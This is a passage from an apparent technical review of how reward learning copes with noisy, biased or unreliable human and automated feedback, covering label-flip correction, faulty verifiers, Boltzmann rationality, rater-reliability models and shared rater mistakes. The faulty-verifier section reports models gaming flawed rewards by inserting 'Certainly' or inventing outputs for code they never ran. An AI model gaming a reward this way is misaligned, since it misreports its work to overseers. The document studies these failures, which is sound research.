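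This is the clearest evidence here that modelling a pattern can beat modelling noise, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated flips depended on the kind of features the method uses, although the researchers created some mismatch by limiting its flip model to answer length. The choice of method also affected the quality of the small model's text much less than its accuracy on test pairs. Its answers beat the starting model's 70 per cent of the time with the new method and 64 per cent with plain DPO. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model converges to the right answer if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip model converges if the language model's preferences are accurate, but neither proof covers a learner that starts with both wrong.

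*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates for each pair whether the label is sound, flipped or a near tie. In a test where the flips fell on hard pairs and affected 5 per cent of the labels, a flipped pair received a higher flip estimate than an unflipped pair only 29 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. This rate was still just below chance when 20 per cent of labels were flipped, and reached 59 per cent when 30 per cent were. Overseers are also likely to err most on hard comparisons, so this is a serious weakness for detecting real mistakes.

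### Wrong answer keys and faulty verifiers

Two studies from 2026 examine a related form of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program called a verifier checks each answer, often against a stored solution, and the model earns a reward if the answer passes. The studies measure what happens when a model optimises a reward with known faults, which come from errors in the stored solutions or the verifier. They did not test overseers who compare answers.

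Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a finding that a model could learn mathematics almost as well from wrong solutions as from correct ones. They found that many of the supposedly wrong solutions were right, for example because a problem had several valid answers and the original dataset recognised only one. After removing 16.4 per cent of the data, they had 12,769 problems with wrong solutions. Models trained on these were 8.5 to 10 per cent less accurate on three sets of mathematics tests than models trained on clean data, and did no better than models rewarded only for putting their answers in a box.

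They then tried five improved training algorithms on data with half the solutions wrong. One applied forward correction using the true noise rate. None of the five gained more than 2 per cent on all the tests at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 per cent below the standard algorithm on clean data. According to Zhu and Kang, the correction failed because it assumes that errors are independent of the question. The same model had produced the wrong solutions before training, so they were answers it already tended to give, and it earned 149 per cent more reward on them than on the correct solutions.

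Human errors did similar damage. The researchers took 600 examples from a dataset of questions that people had translated into database queries, and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Five models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. Forward correction again did not consistently help. These annotators wrote answers instead of judging a system's behaviour, but their mistakes occurred naturally, so this part of the study is more relevant to overseers than the synthetic flips are.

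Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models, OLMo and Qwen, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task with an exact answer, and built faults into the verifier. The table gives the share of test problems that each trained model solved on one attempt. Before training, OLMo solved 16 per cent and Qwen solved 21 per cent.

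| Fault in the verifier | OLMo3-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 93.0% | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 54.3% | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 2.0% | 0.6% |

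Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematically rejecting one format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format and then received correct rewards. Systematically accepting wrong answers was much more harmful. With the 10 per cent tolerance, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. Right and wrong answers then earned the same reward, and progress stopped.

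The two keywords had different effects because they led to different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" added the word to otherwise sensible reasoning. Those rewarded for "python" wrote code that they could not run and invented its output, so their accuracy collapsed. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, training worked nearly as well as with a faultless verifier.

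The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the damage to training. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the true value. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start than the two-sided version, but the models trained with it ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Using an exact verifier on one step in ten repaired most of the damage from a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

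Human overseers are less consistent than these verifiers, and in RLHF the policy usually trains against a reward model rather than directly on the overseers' verdicts. These differences may offer little protection, because a reward model that learns a mistake its raters share will repeat it on every answer with the feature that triggers it, much as the faulty verifiers did. As optimisation makes that feature more common, the error rate may rise far above the rate found in an audit of the starting model's answers.

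## Errors as limited rationality

People make more mistakes on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which a constant flip rate doesn't account for. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of choosing the worse of two options is σ(−β × gap). The table compares this model with judges who always know the better option but whose labels flip 20 per cent of the time.

| Reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Constant flip rate |
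|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 48% | 45% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 5% | 0.2% | 20% |

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) acknowledges that the model misses much about human decisions, but says this link between difficulty and error is an important property that the model captures correctly. The model handles slips less well. If 5 of 100 raters press the wrong key on a pair with a true gap of 5, and the rest choose correctly, a fit with β = 1 gives a gap of only 2.9.

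*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from the condition that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. The odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, while the differences in value add, and only an exponential turns sums into products in this way. The argument needs at least three options. With two, any rising curve meets the condition, so the argument gives no special reason to use the exponential form for pairwise comparisons.

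Pitis offers the condition as a rule for designing agents, not as a description of people, and it fails when options are nearly identical. Suppose a person can carry a cup to the left or right of a vase, and both ways are equally good. If the learner lists one path on the left and nine almost identical paths on the right, the model predicts that the person will go right 90 per cent of the time.

### What comparisons reveal about β

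If an overseer chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time, then β times the reward gap is 1. The gap could be 1 with β at 1, or 10 with β at 0.1, and more comparisons will not show which is true. As *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the value of β depends on the unit the researcher uses to measure utility.

Assuming the wrong β hardly matters when all the comparisons come from one source. Doubling the assumed β halves every estimated reward but doesn't change the ranking, and a developer can adjust the strength of optimisation to compensate. The error matters much more when the learner combines sources. Suppose people compare A with C on a small, jerky screen, where their β is 0.5, and B with C on a good screen, where it is 2. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so people choose A over C 73 per cent of the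 time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 throughout estimates that A is better than C by 1 and B is better than C by 2, so it ranks B above A. Dividing each estimate by the correct β recovers the true gaps of 2 and 1.

To separate β from the reward scale, the learner needs something of known value. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches payments to the options. The learner can then infer β from how readily people switch their choice for a given sum.

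Response times can also help show how strong a preference is. In the model used by *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap until it reaches a threshold, so wider gaps produce faster and more reliable choices. Without response times, this model reduces to Bradley-Terry. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times as a signal of preference strength.

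### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one value for every kind of feedback. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for learning from demonstrations still require the designer to choose β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating β separately for each kind of feedback helps.

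Their main experiments used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, with a reward for stepping on each of four colours. Simulated people demonstrated a route, compared two finished routes, or chose when to stop a robot on its way. In a calibration phase, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. They scored the result by regret, which is 0 if a robot optimising the inferred reward does as well as one optimising the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than a robot moving at random.

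When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average. For very noisy people, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than using the default β of 1, and it did about as well as using the true β.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a learner starts with two equally plausible rewards. Under the true reward, option A is better by 2, and under the false one, option B is better by 2. The overseer chooses B by mistake. The learner's odds in favor of the false reward become e^(2β) to 1, which is 1.5 to 1 if the learner assumes β = 0.2, about 7 to 1 at β = 1 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who cannot estimate β well to guess low.

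They also argue that a low β does no harm when the overseer never errs, because the true reward is then among the best-fitting ones at any β. The proof drops the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is false in general. If option A is better than option B by 0.1 and the overseer always chooses A, a reward that puts A ahead by 1 fits the choices better than the true reward does. Their experiments support a weaker claim, since underestimating β made the inferred reward values less accurate but barely affected the behaviour of a robot that optimised them.

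### The case for a fitted β when people are biased

A fitted β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases that the learner knew nothing about. This is the best argument for treating errors as generic noise. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three biases:

- *myopia*, which gives too little weight to later rewards
- an *extremal bias*, which gives too much weight to the most intense moments
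- *optimism*, which overestimates the chance of good outcomes (its reverse is pessimism)

For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under the first two biases. When people had both at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a learner with an exact model of the biases. The fitted β removed about four fifths of the avoidable regret, and the standard errors, around 0.1, are too large to distinguish it from the exact model. Nobody has an exact model of a real person's biases, whereas fitting β needed only 20 pieces of calibration feedback and no theory of people's errors. Fitting β also helped with both biases in a simulated driving task.

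A likely reason is that a myopic person still prefers more reward to less. Their choices point roughly the right way but carry less information about what happens later. A lower β makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from those choices, and much of the gain came from this. Lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought it closer to the fitted β for myopic demonstrations, and raising it to 5 made the results worse.

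Fitting β did not help with optimism. The best β varied from one reward to another, so a value calibrated on known rewards did not work for other rewards. At strong levels of optimism, no Boltzmann chooser behaved like the biased person, whatever its reward. In extreme cases of both optimism and myopia, every candidate reward fitted the behaviour about equally well, so the learner could not identify the true one.

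Optimism distorts planning, however, and people can compare two finished routes without planning. Given the reliability of each kind of feedback, a learner can request the better one. Ghosal and colleagues found that the most informative kind depends on β even if people are equally rational when giving each kind. Demonstrations are more informative at high β, because the person picks from every possible route. At low β, comparisons are more informative, because the learner can choose two routes that differ in an informative way, while a careless demonstrator will probably produce one of the many routes that reveal little.

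The researchers then tested seven people on the same kind of grid. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. They fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. The fitted values improved learning from demonstrations compared with β = 1 (p = 0.02), and the benefit was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). They made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

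This is encouraging evidence about clumsy control under time pressure. It is less informative about other errors, because the screen showed what each colour was worth and, for comparisons, how long each route spent on each colour. Participants therefore had little chance to be ignorant, miss something or misread the question. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

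### Noise in six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, extended the comparison to six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. For comparisons, they added random noise to the true rewards and relabelled each pair using the noisy rewards. As in the Boltzmann model, labels flipped most often for pairs with similar rewards.

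Noisier feedback generally made the learned reward correlate less with the true one. In two simulated running tasks, this correlation fell substantially for ratings and comparisons but was more stable for descriptions. Agents trained on these rewards still often performed surprisingly well. Moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, particularly with corrections, and the researchers suggest that it acted like label smoothing.

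These results are weak evidence of how much harm real overseers' errors would do. Metz and colleagues say that the noise they used may underestimate human error, because people also misclick and misunderstand. A misclick can reverse an obvious comparison as easily as a close one, and a misunderstanding can reverse a whole class of obvious comparisons in the same direction.

### Why a low β cannot correct a bias

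In the earlier example of the correct but plain answer, the estimated gap had the wrong sign at every positive β. A low β keeps a learner that starts undecided closer to undecided, but cannot make it favor the correct answer.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, demonstrated this with questions that tend to trigger known biases. In one classic example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated labels favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, language models trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or with random values of β, all answered about 1.7 per cent of test questions correctly,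 down from 42.4 per cent before training.

Their own method gives each label a separate β. Another language model estimates the probability D that the recorded preference reflects a cognitive bias, and the label gets β = σ(30 × (0.4 − D)). A label with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. If one sound label has D = 0.3 and three biased labels have D = 0.5, fixing β at 1 gives an estimated gap of −1.1, in favour of the biased answer. The separate values give +2.6, because the sound label outweighs the three biased ones together. Accuracy after training rose to 67.6 per cent, and was still 53.5 per cent when biased labels outnumbered sound ones five to one.

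This was possible because the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85 per cent accurate, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points relative to the fixed β. For the four on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the model improved by at most 1 point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way. On the smaller dataset, a β that depended only on the question, and not on the chosen answer, gave an accuracy of 9.4 per cent, compared with 9.9 per cent for a fixed β. Such a β lowers the weight of sound and biased labels on the same question equally.

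So although the method changes only β, the judge supplies a specific account of the errors. The method also needs some sound labels, because if every label on a question favours the biased answer, no set of positive weights will reverse the result.

### A separate β for each feature

β can also differ between raters, or depend on what a rater knows. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, instead vary it between features of the task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget about the distance to a laptop. With a single β, the learner concludes that the laptop hardly matters. Merker and colleagues multiply each feature's contribution to the reward by its own β. If the β for the laptop is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about its importance. They therefore cannot show whether the person did not care about the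 laptop or did not attend to it.

The method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations. It then gives those features a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones. Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. On a scale where the full range of rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when the robot showed what it had learned before asking. The differences are statistically clear but small.

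A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. The learner discards what the old demonstrations implied about neglected features and chooses pairs that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat a standard method by 13 per cent after five comparisons. In a study of another 12 people, both this method and telling participants which feature to focus on improved the learned reward.

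The drawback of directing an overseer's attention to one feature is that their answers do not reveal how to weigh it against the rest. In simulations with a single neglected feature, learners that directed attention to it improved quickly, then got worse as comparisons accumulated. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

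## Estimating how reliable each rater is

Reliability varies between raters as well as between features of a task. Some raters know the subject well, some rush, and some click at random to collect the fee. Developers rarely know in advance how reliable each rater is, but they can estimate it from the pattern of agreement between raters, even without correct answers to check against. The learner can then give more weight to the more reliable raters.

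### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method comes from medical statistics. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates each observer's error rates in patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. The model gives every item a hidden true label and every rater a confusion matrix. The entry C(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true label is t, so the matrix is a noise transition matrix for one person. The model assumes that raters err independently of each other given the true label.

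A confusion matrix contains more information about a rater than a single accuracy score does. Suppose a lenient rater approves 95 per cent of acceptable answers and 60 per cent of unacceptable ones. An approval from this rater is weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the answer is acceptable by only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6. A rejection is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that the answer is unacceptable by 0.4 / 0.05, or 8.

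The learner has to find the true labels and the matrices together, and each would be easy to estimate given the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between them, often starting from the majority vote:

- *Expectation step.* For each item, the learner computes the probability of each possible true label. This is proportional to how common label t is overall, multiplied by C(t, k) for every rater who labelled the item, where k is the label that the rater gave.
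- *Maximisation step.* The learner treats these probabilities as fractional counts and updates the matrices. The new C(t, k) is the share of items with true label t to which the rater gave label k. The learner also updates how common each label is.

For example, suppose the two labels are equally common, one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time. If the first approves an answer and the others reject it, the odds that it is acceptable are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8. In the next step, the item counts as 0.8 of a correct label for the first rater and 0.2 of a correct label for each of the others. No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the recorded labels, but it may stop at a local optimum.

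It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal accuracy. Take raters who err equally often on both of two labels, and let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of two of them. If their errors are independent, then:

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

If three raters have accuracies of 95, 80 and 70 per cent, the first and second will agree on 77 per cent of items, the first and third on 68 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. These agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. If a₁ is the first rater's accuracy, then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24 = 0.81, so a₁ is 95 per cent.

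The square root could also be negative. Accuracies of 5, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same agreement, with every true label reversed. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) excludes the reversed solution by requiring each rater to be more likely to approve an acceptable item than an unacceptable one. Small samples cause another problem. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* points out that EM often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as in Dawid and Skene's original paper, and that such values are usually implausible. Its software therefore uses Bayesian estimation by default.

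### Adding the difficulty of each item

The basic model can mistake a hard workload for a lack of skill, because it has no term for how difficult an item is. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) adds one:

P(correct label) = σ(skill × ease)

A rater with a skill of 1 is right 95 per cent of the time when the ease is 3 and 55 per cent when it is 0.2. This resembles the Boltzmann model, with skill in place of β and ease in place of the reward gap. Ease is always positive, but skill can be negative if a rater can tell the labels apart but reverses them, out of malice or a consistent misunderstanding. The learner can then correct the labels by reversing them again.

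Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. Good raters were right on 95 per cent of the hard images, bad ones on 54 per cent, and everyone was right on the easy ones. The method mislabelled 4.5 per cent of the images, compared with 8.4 per cent for Dawid-Skene and 11.2 per cent for majority vote. (The paper gives the ratio as 25 good raters to each bad one, but a majority of such raters would almost never be wrong. The results fit the opposite ratio.)

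They also paid 20 people online to say whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, a judgement that depends on a muscle around the eyes. Their method agreed with two trained experts on 78 per cent of the photographs, and majority vote agreed with them on 72 per cent. Always answering "no" would have scored 64 per cent.

Han and colleagues use a fuller model from educational testing, in which a rater may also guess correctly:

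P(correct label) = g + (1 − g) × σ(d × (skill − difficulty))

Here g is the chance of guessing the right label and d is how sharply the item separates skilled raters from unskilled ones. Each rater has one skill for positive items and another for negative ones. This is useful even when the raters are professionals. In one of their datasets, five dentists rated the same thousands of X-rays for early tooth decay and differed greatly in how many they marked as positive.

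### Reliability in pairwise comparisons

For comparisons, the hidden quantity is a reward for each option instead of a true label. *Crowd-BT*, from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gives each rater a probability η of reporting the true preference:

P(rater chooses A over B) = η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

This is symmetric label noise with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each rater. If η is one half, the rater's choices have no effect on the estimated rewards. If η is near zero, each choice counts as evidence for the option the rater rejected.

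Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters comparing 100 objects and measured the share of pairs that each method ranked correctly. They started Crowd-BT either by trusting every rater fully or by testing each one on five pairs with known answers.

| Average accuracy of raters | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, trusting everyone | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
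| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

In the last row, most raters are wrong more often than right. A learner that starts by trusting them ends up with the ranking reversed, but giving it the correct order for five pairs is enough to fix this. The gain was much smaller with real raters, who judged which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy rose from 68.2 per cent with plain Bradley-Terry to 69.8 per cent.

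The main alternative to Crowd-BT is the Boltzmann model with a separate β for each rater. Crowd-BT suits errors from misclicks and inattention, which affect obvious comparisons nearly as often as moderately close ones, while a low β suits errors from limited skill.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fit this second model with EM in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. To update a rater's β, the learner adds up the estimated reward gaps between the rater's chosen and rejected options, then divides by a weighted sum of the squared gaps. Raters who mostly choose options with high estimated rewards get a high β, random clickers get a β near zero, and raters who reverse their answers get a negative β. The learner then re-estimates the rewards, giving more weight to raters whose β is far from zero. It must also fix the scale of the rewards, because that scale and β cannot be determined separately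 from choices alone. The researchers prove that the likelihood never falls and that the process converges, though not necessarily to the best solution.

### How much the estimates improve the result

Estimating each rater's reliability improves rankings a little when the raters are good and a lot when many are bad. Shejole and colleagues tested eight methods on 250,249 judgements in which 4,091 people chose the older of two faces, using the real ages of the people pictured as the truth. Their method ordered 79.21 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 79.17 per cent for Crowd-BT and 79.01 per cent for plain Bradley-Terry. On a smaller dataset about reading difficulty, their method scored 69.6 per cent, Crowd-BT 70.0 per cent and Bradley-Terry 68.0 per cent. An earlier method with the same choice model did almost as well as theirs on both datasets, but took about ten times as long.

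The people who collected the face comparisons had already removed raters who failed on obvious pairs, which may explain the tiny gain. Shejole and colleagues then added simulated spammers until they made up 44 per cent of the raters. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some gave reversed answers. Plain Bradley-Terry became much less accurate, while the methods with a separate β for each rater held up best. FactorBT, a 2019 method that models influences such as screen position, did not outperform them. When the sides are shuffled, always choosing the left produces random answers, so knowing the cause adds little.

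Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer found a similar pattern in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). Their method, BBQ, allows for random answers as Christiano and colleagues did, but gives each rater a separate probability q of making a real judgement. This model is mathematically the same as Crowd-BT with η = (1 + q) / 2, so BBQ differs mainly in how it estimates the parameters. It uses priors to keep the estimates from becoming extreme, and EM to weight each choice by the probability that it was a real judgement. If q is 0.8, a choice that the current rewards make 95 per cent likely gets a weight of 0.88, and the opposite choice gets 0.29.

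The real datasets had no true ranking to compare with, so Aczel and colleagues resampled the data many times and measured how often each method put the same item first as it had on the full dataset. With screened raters of compressed images, BBQ did so 99.8 per cent of the time, Crowd-BT 98.6 per cent and a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without rater quality 98.9 per cent. With unscreened raters, the figures were 62, 33 and 24 per cent. On the full unscreened data, only BBQ ranked the reference image first, as it should be. That is better evidence than stability alone, because a bias shared by all the raters could also produce a stable ranking.

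In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to preference labels in which raters chose answer A, answer B or a tie. They trained language models on the inferred labels, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed, and compared this with ordinary training on labels that counted every rater equally. One of their datasets, MultiPref, had 10,461 pairs of answers labelled by 227 people.

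With DPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, rose from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent. With a Qwen model, the Arena-Hard rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The largest gain on MultiPref was with Qwen and SimPO, a variant of DPO, where the length-adjusted rate rose from 73.1 to 80.1 per cent.

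It is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing which raters are reliable. The method classed 29 per cent of the MultiPref pairs as ties and dropped them, compared with 12 per cent under equal voting, so it also removed many contested pairs. To check this, Huang and colleagues instead dropped the pairs that raters had said they were least confident about, which produced about half of the Arena-Hard gain and a fifth of the length-adjusted gain. Their second dataset did not identify the raters, so they treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one rater. Most results improved there too, although the reliability estimated for a position may not describe any actual person. Both benchmarks are also scored by language models, and those scores may reflect some of the same preferences as the raters' labels.

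Developers can apply the same models to AI judges. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward gap by a separate number for each judge, which is equivalent to giving each judge its own β. This method matched human rankings of summaries and dialogue better than averaging the judges did. The estimated reliability correlated closely with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A). A judge can avoid cycles and still be biased, for instance by always preferring the longer text.

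### Choosing which rater to ask

A learner with reliability estimates can also decide who should answer the next question. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume that it knows each teacher's β and choose the teacher whose answer should, on average, reduce the error in the learned reward most. ("Teacher" is their word for an overseer.)

A less rational teacher is often a better choice than the most rational one. Suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 1. A teacher with β = 10 will choose A more than 99 per cent of the time in either case, so the learner finds out almost nothing about the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 1 will choose A 62 per cent of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 73 per cent if it is 1, so the learner can tell the two apart from repeated answers. In simulated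 restaurant comparisons with 21 teachers, the method selected highly rational teachers first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered. It performed better than always asking the most rational teacher. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real learners may not know β and that the Boltzmann model leaves out systematic biases.

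If the raters' reliability is unknown, some questions have to be used to test them. Chen and colleagues choose the rater and the pair of items to compare together, with an adjustable weight on learning about the rater. When they set this weight to zero in simulation, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, because the learner kept assigning pairs to bad raters.

### When raters share a mistake

Suppose three raters mark answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Raters 1 and 2 are both right on the same 70 per cent of the answers and both wrong on the other 30 per cent because they share a misconception, so they always agree. Rater 3 is right on 90 per cent and makes errors independently of them. Raters 1 and 2 each agree with rater 3 when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of the answers.

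The Dawid-Skene model estimates that raters 1 and 2 are perfect and that rater 3 is 66 per cent accurate. The algorithm has found the best fit. If the two labels are equally common and rater 3 errs equally often on both, these estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of labels, so no other estimates have a higher likelihood. The true accuracies fit much worse under the model's assumption that raters err independently, because raters 1 and 2 would then agree on only 58 per cent of the answers.

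The inferred labels are right 70 per cent of the time, no better than majority vote, while following rater 3 alone would give 90 per cent. A developer who used the scores to dismiss the lowest-rated person would lose rater 3, the most accurate of the group, and one who used them to assign hard questions would send those questions to raters 1 and 2.

The scores still measure independent errors. If raters 1 and 2 also press the wrong key on 5 per cent of answers, independently of each other, their true accuracy falls to 68 per cent. The model estimates it at 95 per cent, which accounts for the slips but not the misconception.

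These methods can therefore detect spam, carelessness and differences in skill, because such errors make a rater disagree with the others. They can also detect one person's misreading of the question, such as a reversed scale. They cannot detect ignorance that most raters share, a fault that the display hides from everyone, or an instruction that most people misread in the same way. (Nor does a single score per rater capture expertise that varies by topic.)

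Modelling difficulty does not solve this. In Whitehill and colleagues' model, anyone with positive skill has at least a 50% chance of being right on even the hardest item, so the model assumes that no question misleads most competent raters. Han and colleagues' model does allow such questions when the chance of guessing correctly is low. But if every rater approves an answer, it may be acceptable and easy to judge, or unacceptable and very hard to judge. Both explanations fit the same labels, and a prior that raters are competent favours the first.

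Raters who disagree with the majority may also hold a legitimate minority view. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested ways of filtering out unreliable annotators on subjective tasks and found that these filters often remove people who disagree rather than people who are careless.

### What known answers can change

Items with known answers can reveal a shared mistake, but the way the learner uses them matters. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, they only had to supply a starting point. That doesn't work for the three raters above. The table shows what happens if EM starts from their true accuracies:

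| Round of EM | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 86% |
| 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 3 | 97% | 68% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 66% |

Whitehill and colleagues suggest fixing the true labels of known items inside the model, but this is not enough either if few labels are known. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers have known labels, and raters 1 and 2 are wrong on 6 of the 20. A Dawid-Skene fit to all 1,000 answers still gives them an estimated accuracy of 99.4 per cent, because their perfect agreement on the other 980 outweighs the 6 errors.

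The developer can instead estimate the accuracies from the known items alone and hold them fixed. With the true values of 70, 70 and 90 per cent, the odds are 9 to 5.4 in favour of rater 3 whenever the other two both disagree with rater 3, so the learner follows the most accurate rater. With twenty known items, rater 3 would score higher than the others about nine times in ten. But if a fourth rater shared the misconception, three votes at 70 per cent would outweigh rater 3 by 12.7 to 9. The learner therefore also needs to account for the raters' shared errors. These can be detected from the known items, because raters 1 and 2 would both be wrong on about 2 of the 20 answers if their errors were independent, rather than on 6.

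The choice of test items matters as much as their number. In the face dataset, the test pairs had large age gaps, so they could expose raters who weren't looking at the faces, but not those who misjudge age in the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers without an expert could treat the answer to a pair as known if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90 per cent agree. Such pairs would help to catch spammers, but they could also cause a widespread misconception to be treated as the correct answer. To expose shared mistakes, the test has to include questions that are likely to fool the raters, with answers from a source other than the raters' consensus.

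## Modelling false beliefs and biased planning

A learner can correct for a mistake that many people share if it has a model of how the mistake arises. Most such models describe people who act, such as drivers or game players, rather than people who give ratings. These models matter most when a bias makes someone repeatedly choose what they do not want. If a person smokes every day but wishes to quit, a Boltzmann learner will infer that they value smoking, and further observations will only make it more certain.

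### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, let the learner consider more explanations. Their model describes a person by five properties and infers all of them together:

- a utility for each outcome
- beliefs, which are probabilities over possible states of the world
- a discount rate k, which multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd)
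- a type, which says whether the person discounts at all and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated
- a noise parameter, which plays the part of β

This form of discounting is called hyperbolic, and it makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and delays measured in days, $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $110 is worth $55 and the $100 is worth $100, so the person takes the $100. A naive person does not foresee this change, while a sophisticated person does and plans around it.

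The paper's examples are about choosing where to eat. Suppose a donut is worth 10, a meal at a vegetarian cafe is worth 24, and k is 1. Two identical donut shops are four and five steps away. The cafe is eight steps away by a route that passes the farther donut shop, or ten steps away by a detour.

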